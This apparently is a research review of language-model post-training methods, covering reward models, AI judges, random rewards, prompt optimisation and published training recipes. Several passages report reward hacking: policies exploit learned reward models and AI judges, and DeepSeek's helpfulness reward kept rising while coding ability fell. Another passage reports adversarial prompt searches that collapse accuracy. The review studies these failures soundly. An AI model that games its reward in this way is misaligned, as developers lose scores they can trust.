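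The second criterion helps only if the judge already knows what is correct. General principles may work better for politeness or refusing dangerous requests, where one rule covers many prompts, but medical and science questions hardly test that possibility.

The judge's ability matters less when it has a detailed rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of several sizes. The policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when the judges had rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 when they did not. The gain was largest, at 0.047, with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

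A policy can learn to exploit an AI judge, just as it can a reward model. Tang and colleagues used a judge only to evaluate short answers, partly because they considered its scores easy to overoptimise.

### When the more accurate reward model teaches worse

A learned reward model replaces written criteria with a single score fitted to comparisons. Developers usually pick one by how accurately it ranks the responses in a benchmark. The theorem on reward variance implies that accuracy is not enough, and Razin and colleagues measured how much each property mattered in practice. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own responses and the rest between responses from a public dataset. Three of the five show the pattern:

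| Share of prompts with comparisons from the policy's own responses | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66 | 63 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64 | 76 |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59 | 76 |

The last reward model would score highest on a benchmark made from the dataset, but it was the worst of the five at ranking the policy's own outputs. Training with reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

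Across these five reward models and the perfectly accurate one described earlier, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 when measured on the dataset's. These correlations are negative largely because of the perfectly accurate model, which the researchers had deliberately made slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

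High reward variance does not help if the reward model ranks responses incorrectly. Among four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the most widely spread scores. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in true reward. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting model. Accuracy still matters, but a developer should measure it on the policy's own responses and check that the reward model gives those responses sufficiently different scores.

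### The model's own confidence

A developer can also reward a response for being probable under the starting model, without any outside judgement. This might work because models are often more confident when they are right. Researchers call it sharpening, since it concentrates probability on responses that were already likely. If sharpening accounted for all the gains from reinforcement learning, developers could get the same gains without a verifier.

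The target formula shows what this reward aims at. With $r = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$,

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(\log \pi_{\text{ref}})/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

At $\alpha = 4$, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) draws from this distribution without any training. It proves that lowering the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, does not have the same effect, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose one opening word has a single continuation with total probability 0.4, and another has three with probability 0.2 each. At $\alpha = 2$, the sharpened distribution starts with the first word 57% of the time, because $0.4^2$ is more than $3 \times 0.2^2$. Sampling at the equivalent low temperature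 starts with the first word only 31% of the time, because it squares the opening words' total probabilities, giving $0.4^2$ against $0.6^2$.

Their sampler extends a response block by block. After each block it repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the model itself proposes the rewrites, the chance of keeping one is

$$\min\left\{1,\; \left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right\}$$

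At $\alpha = 4$, a rewrite that is half as probable as the old version survives one time in eight.

Karan and Du report that their sampler nearly matched GRPO on the mathematics problems of MATH500 and could beat it on programming and general requests, without losing variety. The GRPO models had been trained on mathematics, so the comparison on the other tasks favoured the sampler. The sampler is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) draws from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

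Results were less favourable on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the sampler on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, about the same as when the model always chose its most probable next token. On 90 problems from earlier years, accuracy stayed at 10.0%. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

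Studies that compare a sampling method with a training method can't isolate the effect of the reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used the same leave-one-out training with two different rewards. One group of policies learned from whether the final answer was correct, and the other from the starting model's log-probability of the response. Neither group had a KL penalty.

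| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5 3B, MATH500 | Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| Karan and Du's sampler, no training | 46.3 | 65.8 | 27.6 |
| Trained on likelihood, best checkpoint | 40.9 | 63.5 | 35.4 |
| Trained on likelihood, end of training | 1.9 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| Trained on correct answers, end of training | 51.5 | 66.9 | 40.9 |

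Sharpening improved scores, especially on the easier test. Beam search, an older method of looking for a highly probable response, reached 69.2% with Qwen2.5, more than training on correct answers did. But it added almost nothing on AIME 2024. The sampler's results may be too low because of its implementation or settings. At $\alpha = 1$ it should reproduce ordinary sampling, but in these tests it scored 7 to 11 points below the untrained models.

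Training on likelihood kept raising the reward, but accuracy collapsed. The reward tended to favor very short responses, even wrong ones, because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. For example, a 200-token solution with an average probability of 0.95 per token has a total probability of about 0.000035. A wrong two-token answer with a probability of 0.05 per token is about 70 times more probable.

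When Mittal and colleagues calculated likelihood over a fixed length, training no longer collapsed. Final accuracy on MATH500 was 44.5% for Llama and 60.0% for Qwen2.5, about 6 points below fixed-length training on correct answers. This difference is good evidence that a verifier does more than increase the model's confidence.

Results with several attempts per problem support this. After training on correct answers, Qwen3 solved 67% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, up from 46%. This share should not have risen so much if training had only concentrated probability on answers that were already likely. For Qwen2.5 on MATH500, the share stayed at about 88%, so the benefit depends on how difficult the problems are. Combining the two rewards brought small gains at best.

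### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model still improved when they replaced its verifier with coin flips, which should not happen if the verifier supplies necessary information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. The model solved 49.4% of MATH500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
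|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Before training on these rewards, the model already wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions and predicted the output itself, because it could not run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The format reward stopped helping when it was given only to solutions without Python. Correct-answer rewards still helped under the same restriction, so they must have taught or brought out something besides the use of code.

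A random reward should have no effect on average, because it is unrelated to the response. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to GRPO's clipping. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the clipping range is 20%. Increases never reach the upper limit of 1.08, since no probability can exceed 1, but decreases stop counting once the probability falls to 0.72. Random rewards therefore tend to make probable tokens more probable. When they removed clipping in three different ways, the steady improvement disappeared, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

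Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a study in which Qwen2.5-Math 7B was given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and reproduced the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model had probably seen the test during pretraining, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make it retrieve stored answers. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. However, *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping effect too small to explain them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes a model's output less random, which can also cause it to settle on poor answers.

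Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Qwen2.5-Math is so sensitive to prompts that even irrelevant placeholder text sometimes raised its score considerably.

The result also depends on the model. In Shao and colleagues' tests, random and incorrect rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, while rewarding correct answers clearly improved OLMo. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage even for Qwen2.5-Math. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same responses with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. It concludes that random rewards can make existing abilities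 easier to use if the starting model can show them at all.

Amplifying a habit helps only if the habit makes answers more accurate. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B wrote code in 92% of its solutions, but it was right 40% of the time with code and 62% without. Rewarding correct answers led it to use code less, and this change accounted for most of its improvement. A coin-flip reward contains no information about which habits improve accuracy, so a developer would have to test the model afterwards to see whether training had helped.

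Random rewards therefore don't remove the need for informative evaluation, except perhaps where a model's strongest habits already suit the task. Correct answers and rubrics can provide that evaluation in place of a learned reward model. But a verifier can't score tact or good advice, so evaluation of open-ended behaviour still has to come from people's judgements or from a model trained to approximate them.

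## Experiments that compare prompts with changes to the weights

In theory, prompting and fine-tuning have the same target distribution but can produce different sets of distributions. If so, a good prompt should match fine-tuning on some tasks, while no prompt should be enough on others.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put both methods on one scale, the length of a computer program. For a task $T$, a required score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

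$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program with access to the weights. The program may contain a compressed prompt, a few training examples or a small change to the weights, and all of these count towards its length. Standard Python libraries are free. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, so each working program only gives an upper bound.

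Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some of these tasks, a program of about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Reaching the best performance of a model that had only been pretrained typically took a program of megabytes or gigabytes, but after further training, much shorter programs reached the same scores. Judged by program length, further training mostly makes existing abilities easier to call up. This fits the idea that a prompt is evidence about the task, since picking out one of a million equally likely tasks takes only about 20 bits. But program length doesn't account for how hard the program was to find, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe their models as "adapted" rather than "aligned".

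### Rewriting prompts from failures

GEPA, a method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, improves prompts by having a language model read about its failures. It repeats four steps:

1. Run a system with its current prompt on a few training examples. Record the reasoning, the tool calls, the score and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler error.
2. Show these records to a language model and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
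3. Test the new prompt on the same examples and keep it if the score rises.
4. Score every surviving prompt on a validation set. Choose the next one to revise from those that do best on at least one validation example.

The last step keeps specialised prompts as candidates for revision. On four tasks, GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise gained 12 points, compared with 6 for always revising the prompt with the best average score.

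One of the test systems answers questions by searching twice. Its starting prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA rewrote this to explain that the first search usually covers only one part of the question and that the second should look for related documents the first missed. In the new prompt's example, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, so the second query should name the region.

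Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO used 24,000 scored runs for each task.

| Task | Before (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | Scored runs for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
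| Delegating work without leaking private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about 6 points on average and by 19 at most, which the abstract rounds to "up to 20%". The abstract's figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, and counts only the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best prompt. Over the whole search, GEPA used about a sixth as many runs as GRPO on average.

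GEPA differs from GRPO in two ways. It stores what it learns in a prompt instead of the weights, and it learns from written feedback instead of only a numerical score. Part of GEPA's advantage may come from the richer feedback, since a compiler error gives much more information about how to fix a program than a score of zero does. GRPO also barely changed the scores on some tasks, gaining 1 point on HotpotQA and losing 1 on IFBench. These GRPO runs trained a low-rank correction to the weights, but training all the weights gave similar results.

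A prompt written for one model can also improve another. Prompts that GEPA wrote for the Qwen model raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model from OpenAI, by 9 points. Prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12 points.

We can't learn much about alignment from these experiments. PUPA is the most relevant task because it involves a privacy norm, but the other tasks reward correct answers, good searches or following precise instructions. Nobody tested whether a GEPA prompt keeps a model honest when a user wants flattery, or whether a long search against a learned reward model would lead to overoptimisation. The search has no KL penalty, so in principle it could find prompts that exploit a flawed score.

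### Keeping the group comparison but storing the lesson as text

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to GRPO. The method draws several responses to each problem and scores them as GRPO does. The model then summarises each response, compares the successes with the failures and writes down a lesson. It adds the lesson to a list, or uses it to revise or delete an earlier one, and receives the list in its prompt for later problems. If all the responses in a group score the same, the method, like GRPO, learns nothing from them.

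They ran three rounds on 100 mathematics problems, with five attempts at each, using the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and a tool for running code. This produced 48 short lessons. One is to check that a point in a geometry problem lies on the segment, not on its extension. On a problem about two rectangles, the model without the lessons put one rectangle on the wrong side of a line and answered about 106.9. With the lessons, it found two candidate answers, 104 and 294, and rejected 294 because the corresponding point lay outside the segment.

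| Accuracy (%), average of 32 attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Lessons the model wrote without practice | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Lessons from practice, correct answers hidden | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Lessons from practice, one attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Full method | 82.7 | 73.3 |

The second row shows that the model could not have written good advice from the start. The next two rows suggest that the reward and the group comparison matter even when no weights change, although each test has only 30 problems.

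Cai and colleagues also report that their method beat models trained by reinforcement learning, at a cost of about $18 instead of $10,000 or more. But they applied it to DeepSeek, which already outscored those 32-billion-parameter models without any lessons. Reinforcement learning produced the larger gain when models started from similar scores. It raised one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 29.6% to 67.0% on AIME 2024, while written lessons raised another from 29.1% to 33.5%. The two were different versions of Qwen, but that is unlikely to explain why one gained 37 points and the other 4. Some of the larger gain probably came from learning to use the code tool well, which may be difficult to teach in a few dozen sentences.

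How well the method works also depends on what the model can already do. In a small test of web searching, QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, scored 27.5% without lessons and 25.5% with them. The drop is about one question in 51, so it may be chance, but the lessons gave no clear gain.

A prompted model will usually still write fluent text, but a prompt can change its behaviour drastically. Cai and colleagues are therefore only partly right to suggest that the frozen model provides stability in the way a KL penalty does. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for instructions that lower accuracy without contradicting the task. Adding a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, a drop that a person reading the prompt would have had little reason to expect. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder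 from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

### Sampling from a model that outsiders cannot train

Agentic Monte Carlo, which runs several attempts in parallel and replaces weak ones with copies of promising ones, aims directly at the KL-penalised target. Hwang and colleagues tested it on closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with 15 attempts per task:

| Score of GPT-5.1 (maximum 1) | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
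|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Science experiments | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Crafting | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from making 15 attempts and keeping the best. On the crafting task, the full method did worse than best-of-15, probably because the network that predicts future reward discarded attempts that would have succeeded. With the weaker GPT-4.1 Mini, though, the full method beat best-of-15 on crafting, 0.85 to 0.73.

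The comparison with GRPO needs some care because Hwang and colleagues took the GRPO scores in their main comparison from another paper. When both methods used the same 3-billion-parameter model on the science task, Agentic Monte Carlo needed 25 attempts to overtake GRPO. It needed only 5 with GPT-5.1, but the model trained with GRPO in that comparison was much smaller.

The experiments also depart from the theory. The prediction network learns the average future reward, whereas the target formula requires the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward. At the end, the method keeps the attempt with the highest reward instead of drawing one according to the target's probabilities, so it works more like a guided version of best-of-n than like sampling from the target. The method also has to copy half-finished attempts, which is easy in a simulated shop but impossible once an agent has sent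 a real email.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply sampling to alignment proper. They use one learned model to score helpfulness, $r$, and another to score harm, $c$, and set a limit on average harm. The best policy under a KL penalty and this limit has the usual target form with an adjusted reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}$$

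Average harm never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a simple search over samples from the frozen model finds the right value. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 30% of the time and a harmless one otherwise. The harmful response has a helpfulness of 2 and a harm of 1, and the harmless one has a helpfulness of 1. At $\beta = 1$, a target based on helpfulness alone gives the harmful response 54% of the time. Setting $\lambda$ to 2.35 lowers this to 10%.

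Chittepu and colleagues report that best-of-n with the adjusted reward balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the sampling methods they tried, and came close to models fine-tuned with DPO-style losses. The method doesn't update the language model's weights, but it still depends on a reward model and a harm model learned from people's preferences.

### Making an assistant with a few examples

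The strongest early evidence that prompts could replace alignment training came from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first examined how training had changed Llama 2 7B by taking responses from the chat version and comparing the two versions' predictions for each token, given the same preceding text. The chat version's most probable token was also the pretrained version's most probable token 78% of the time, and was among its top three 92% of the time. The largest differences were in words that convey style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

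This shows that the pretrained model has most of the knowledge it needs, but it understates the effect of training because the pretrained model was given text that the chat model had written at every step. An opening word such as "Sorry" or "Sure" can also determine the rest of the response, yet it counts as only one token among two hundred.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example exchanges in the style of a polite, well-organised assistant. It is 1,011 tokens long, or less than 2 kilobytes for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT rate responses to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, using a scale from 1 to 5.

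| Average rating | No examples | URIAL | Official trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

On the two stronger models, the prompt did better than the official training, which for Llama 2 70B included RLHF. Lin and colleagues thought training might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

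Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found a larger gap when they tried the same prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, an established test in which a judge model scores an answer and then a reply to a follow-up question, each out of 10:

| | First reply, URIAL | First reply, trained | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, trained |
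|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt kept its lead only on first replies, and only with Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B (7.49 against 7.31), the two models on which it had led before. Part of its earlier success came from how Lin and colleagues sampled text. They always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With the same settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first reply without a prompt and 7.00 with URIAL.

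Adding good examples to the prompt raised first-reply scores, but the scores stopped improving once the prompt held about 10 to 30 examples. Choosing the extra examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on that benchmark to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the trained version. Gains on another benchmark were smaller and less consistent.

The official versions had much more data than any prompt can hold, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. For first replies, Mistral did equally well either way with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. This is about what one would expect if both methods condition the model on the same evidence.

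Although all the examples were single exchanges, more fine-tuning on them improved second replies, which answer follow-up questions. Adding more of them to the prompt made second replies worse, until they fell below those of the pretrained model with no prompt. A prompt made up only of single exchanges may lead the model to treat every question as the start of a new conversation. Consistent with this, rewriting the URIAL examples as two-turn conversations raised Llama's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44, though the trained version scored 7.73.

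### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

The difference is sharper for single facts. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) tested whether a model given a fact in one order, such as from a name to a description, can use it in the other. When the prompt contained the statement and three worked examples of the task, GPT-3 models of four sizes got 97% to 100% right. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, was also fine-tuned on a larger set of such statements. After it was trained to go from descriptions to names, it got 99.9% right in that order and 0% in reverse.

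The comparison is imperfect because only the prompted models were given worked examples when they answered. Even so, a drop from nearly 100% to zero is a serious problem for the view that supervised fine-tuning is just a longer prompt. An ideal predictor that had learned a fact would use it in either direction, whether it had read the fact in training or in the prompt. Gradient descent makes one sequence of tokens more likely to follow another, but need not make the reverse order more likely.

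For alignment, this means that stating a principle in the training text may not have the same effect as stating it in the prompt. A model can learn a fact in training and still fail to apply it when asked about it from a different direction. Varying the phrasing in the training text may help, as the many paraphrases probably did for the model that learned to answer as Pangolin.

### A prompt that changes what training teaches

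Training prompts can also change what a model learns from the same responses. In the insecure-code experiments, asking for insecure code in the training prompts prevented the wider malicious behavior. In 2025 researchers turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. If the training data shows an unwanted trait, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for that trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

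The Bayesian account of prompts explains why this could work. Suppose that before training, 1% of the characters a model might play are malicious. A malicious character writes insecure code half the time without being asked, and an ordinary one does so 0.1% of the time. One such response then raises the probability that the character is malicious from 1% to 83%. If the prompt asks for insecure code and both characters comply 90% of the time, the response leaves the probability at 1%.

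A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that supervised training pushes the model less towards a response that is already probable. If the instruction raises the response's probability from 0.001 to 0.9, the push on its log-odds falls from 0.999 to 0.1, so the weights change less. Both explanations predict that an instruction works only if it brings out the trait before training. They also suggest that the model should still show the trait when a user asks for it.

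Inoculation is roughly the reverse of context distillation, which trains a model without a prompt to behave as if it had one. Inoculation includes the prompt during training so that the behaviour stays tied to it. In both cases the weights and the prompt have to be chosen together, as the framework implies. But the framework describes only which distributions are possible. Predicting which one training will reach from a given set of examples also requires an account of how models learn.

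### Contrary messages and running costs

A system prompt and a user's message both condition the same model, so a later message can outweigh an earlier instruction. For example, after a prefix of 100 flips with 20 heads, the coin predictor gives the next flip a 21% chance of heads. If a user then adds 100 heads in a row, that forecast rises to 60%. A model whose weights fully encoded a coin that lands heads 20% of the time would stay at 20% whatever the user added.

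Real fine-tuned models fall somewhere between the two, and these experiments do little to show where. Lin and colleagues included 200 harmful or provocative requests in their test. URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's safety rating from 1.57 to 4.29, and a version with eight examples raised it to 4.97, almost as high as the trained model's 5.00. This is good evidence that a prompt can make a pretrained model refuse a single harmful request, but not that the model would keep refusing if the user argued, added counterexamples or claimed that the rules had changed. A prompt also offers no protection once a developer releases the weights, because anyone running the model can leave the prompt out.

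Prompts are also limited in length. A prompt for Mistral 7B v0.2 can hold about 50 of Zhao and colleagues' examples, and one for Llama 3.1 8B can hold a little over 200, while fine-tuning can use thousands. Prompts made of instructions need less space. GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter than those from a rival method that also includes worked examples.

The model has to process the prompt again for every request, although storing intermediate results reduces the computation. Cai and colleagues estimate that answering one mathematics problem costs about $0.02 with DeepSeek and the lessons in its prompt, and $0.005 with a trained 32-billion-parameter model on machines that are always busy. At those prices, the savings cover $10,000 of training after roughly 670,000 problems, though the cheaper model gets more of them wrong.

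## What published training recipes and one failed release show

A developer preparing a model for release has to choose every part of the recipe at once, whereas an experiment can remove one part and leave the rest unchanged. Some developers publish what they chose.

InstructGPT (2022) is the baseline. The most detailed later accounts come from developers that release their models' weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers the company's newer models. *DAPO* (2025) comes from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *Magistral* (2025) from the French company Mistral. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also releases its training data and code.

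| Recipe | Date | Optimiser | Critic | KL penalty in reinforcement learning | Sources of reward | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | March 2022 | PPO | Yes | Yes | Reward model trained on human comparisons | No |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | GRPO | None | Weak, with a reference model that changes | Verifiers; reward models for helpfulness and safety; language rule | No |
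| *DAPO* | March 2025 | GRPO variant | None | None | Answer check; length rule | No |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | GRPO variant | None | None | Verifiers; rules for format, length and language | No |
| Olmo 3 Think (Ettinger and colleagues) | December 2025 | GRPO variant | None | None | Verifiers; AI judge for chat | Yes, before reinforcement learning |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | April 2026 | GRPO for specialist models, then distillation into one | None | Settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models | Verifiers; the model itself as judge, with rubrics | No |

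The table covers only the stages each report describes. Mistral, for example, started from Mistral Medium 3, an existing model whose earlier training may have included preference data.

### DeepSeek-R1: verifiers for reasoning, reward models for the rest

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it on demonstrations first. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, each using 16 responses to each of 32 questions, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore not essential for learning to reason, at least if the pretrained model can already solve some problems. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

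R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. GRPO with verifiers and a small reward for reasoning in one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning responses that the previous model had written and DeepSeek had checked, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
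4. GRPO on all kinds of request, with verifiers for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Score (%) | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

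Training with verifiers restored most of the mathematical ability that R1 lacked after stage 1, but it added only 6 points on general requests, compared with 25 from stage 4. The reward models probably account for much of the stage 4 gain, though that stage also included more training with verifiers.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on the judgements of an earlier DeepSeek model, not on people's choices. The earlier model compared each pair of responses four times, in random order. DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure that winners and losers had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model would not simply favour long answers. It trained the safety reward model on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe.

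DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of stage 4's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Limiting the number of steps is early stopping, which Gao and colleagues found as effective as a KL penalty.

DeepSeek used a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$). It also reset the reference model to the current policy every 400 steps to balance exploration against stability. The penalty evidently did not make it safe to train for long on preference rewards.

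The report also gives a reason to drop the critic, especially for reasoning models. These models often revise or contradict what they have already written, so the final reward is hard to predict from a half-finished response. In a mathematics test with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ did much worse than GRPO, but PPO with $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, did nearly as well. Ahmadian and colleagues had earlier found that $\lambda = 1$ also worked better on summaries and dialogue.

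R1's training still used clipping, but very loosely. In stage 2, DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so a token's probability could grow to 11 times its old value before clipping took effect, and decreases were never clipped. DeepSeek still considers the setting important because lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and higher ones risked instability.

### Reasons for dropping the KL penalty

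DAPO trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewritten so that every answer was an integer. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty for excessive length. The paper left out the KL penalty on the grounds that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to reason at length may have to move much further.

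The final recipe reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for an ordinary GRPO run. The researchers added five changes one after another:

| Recipe, with each change added to those above | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let probabilities rise further before clipping | 38 |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41 |
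| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

None of these rows tests the removal of the KL penalty, so the 20-point gain is no evidence that removing it helped.

Mistral's reason differs from that of DAPO's researchers, who considered the restraint unwanted. *Magistral* argues that under GRPO the policy moves far from the reference model even with the penalty, so keeping a second model in memory is not worthwhile. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, gives the purely practical reason that the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of the two GPUs available.

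Only Ettinger and colleagues claim that dropping the penalty did no harm. They report that it allowed freer updates without causing overoptimisation or instability. The claim is notable because about a fifth of the 105,000 prompts used to train Olmo 3 Think were general chat, for which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the responses from 0 to 1. However, full experiments were too expensive to test every choice, and they tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics, so the evidence that chat training needs no penalty is weaker.

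### Whether the penalty depends on the task

Mittal and colleagues write that people training with verifiers often omit the KL penalty, while those training on tasks such as creative writing generally keep it because the rewards are easier to exploit. They add that several large recipes also use the penalty.

The reports fit this division only loosely. InstructGPT kept the penalty for preference training, and DAPO and Magistral dropped it for reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes the model before V4, recommends adjusting the penalty's strength to the subject and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. But R1 kept a weak penalty for reasoning, and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty even for chat.

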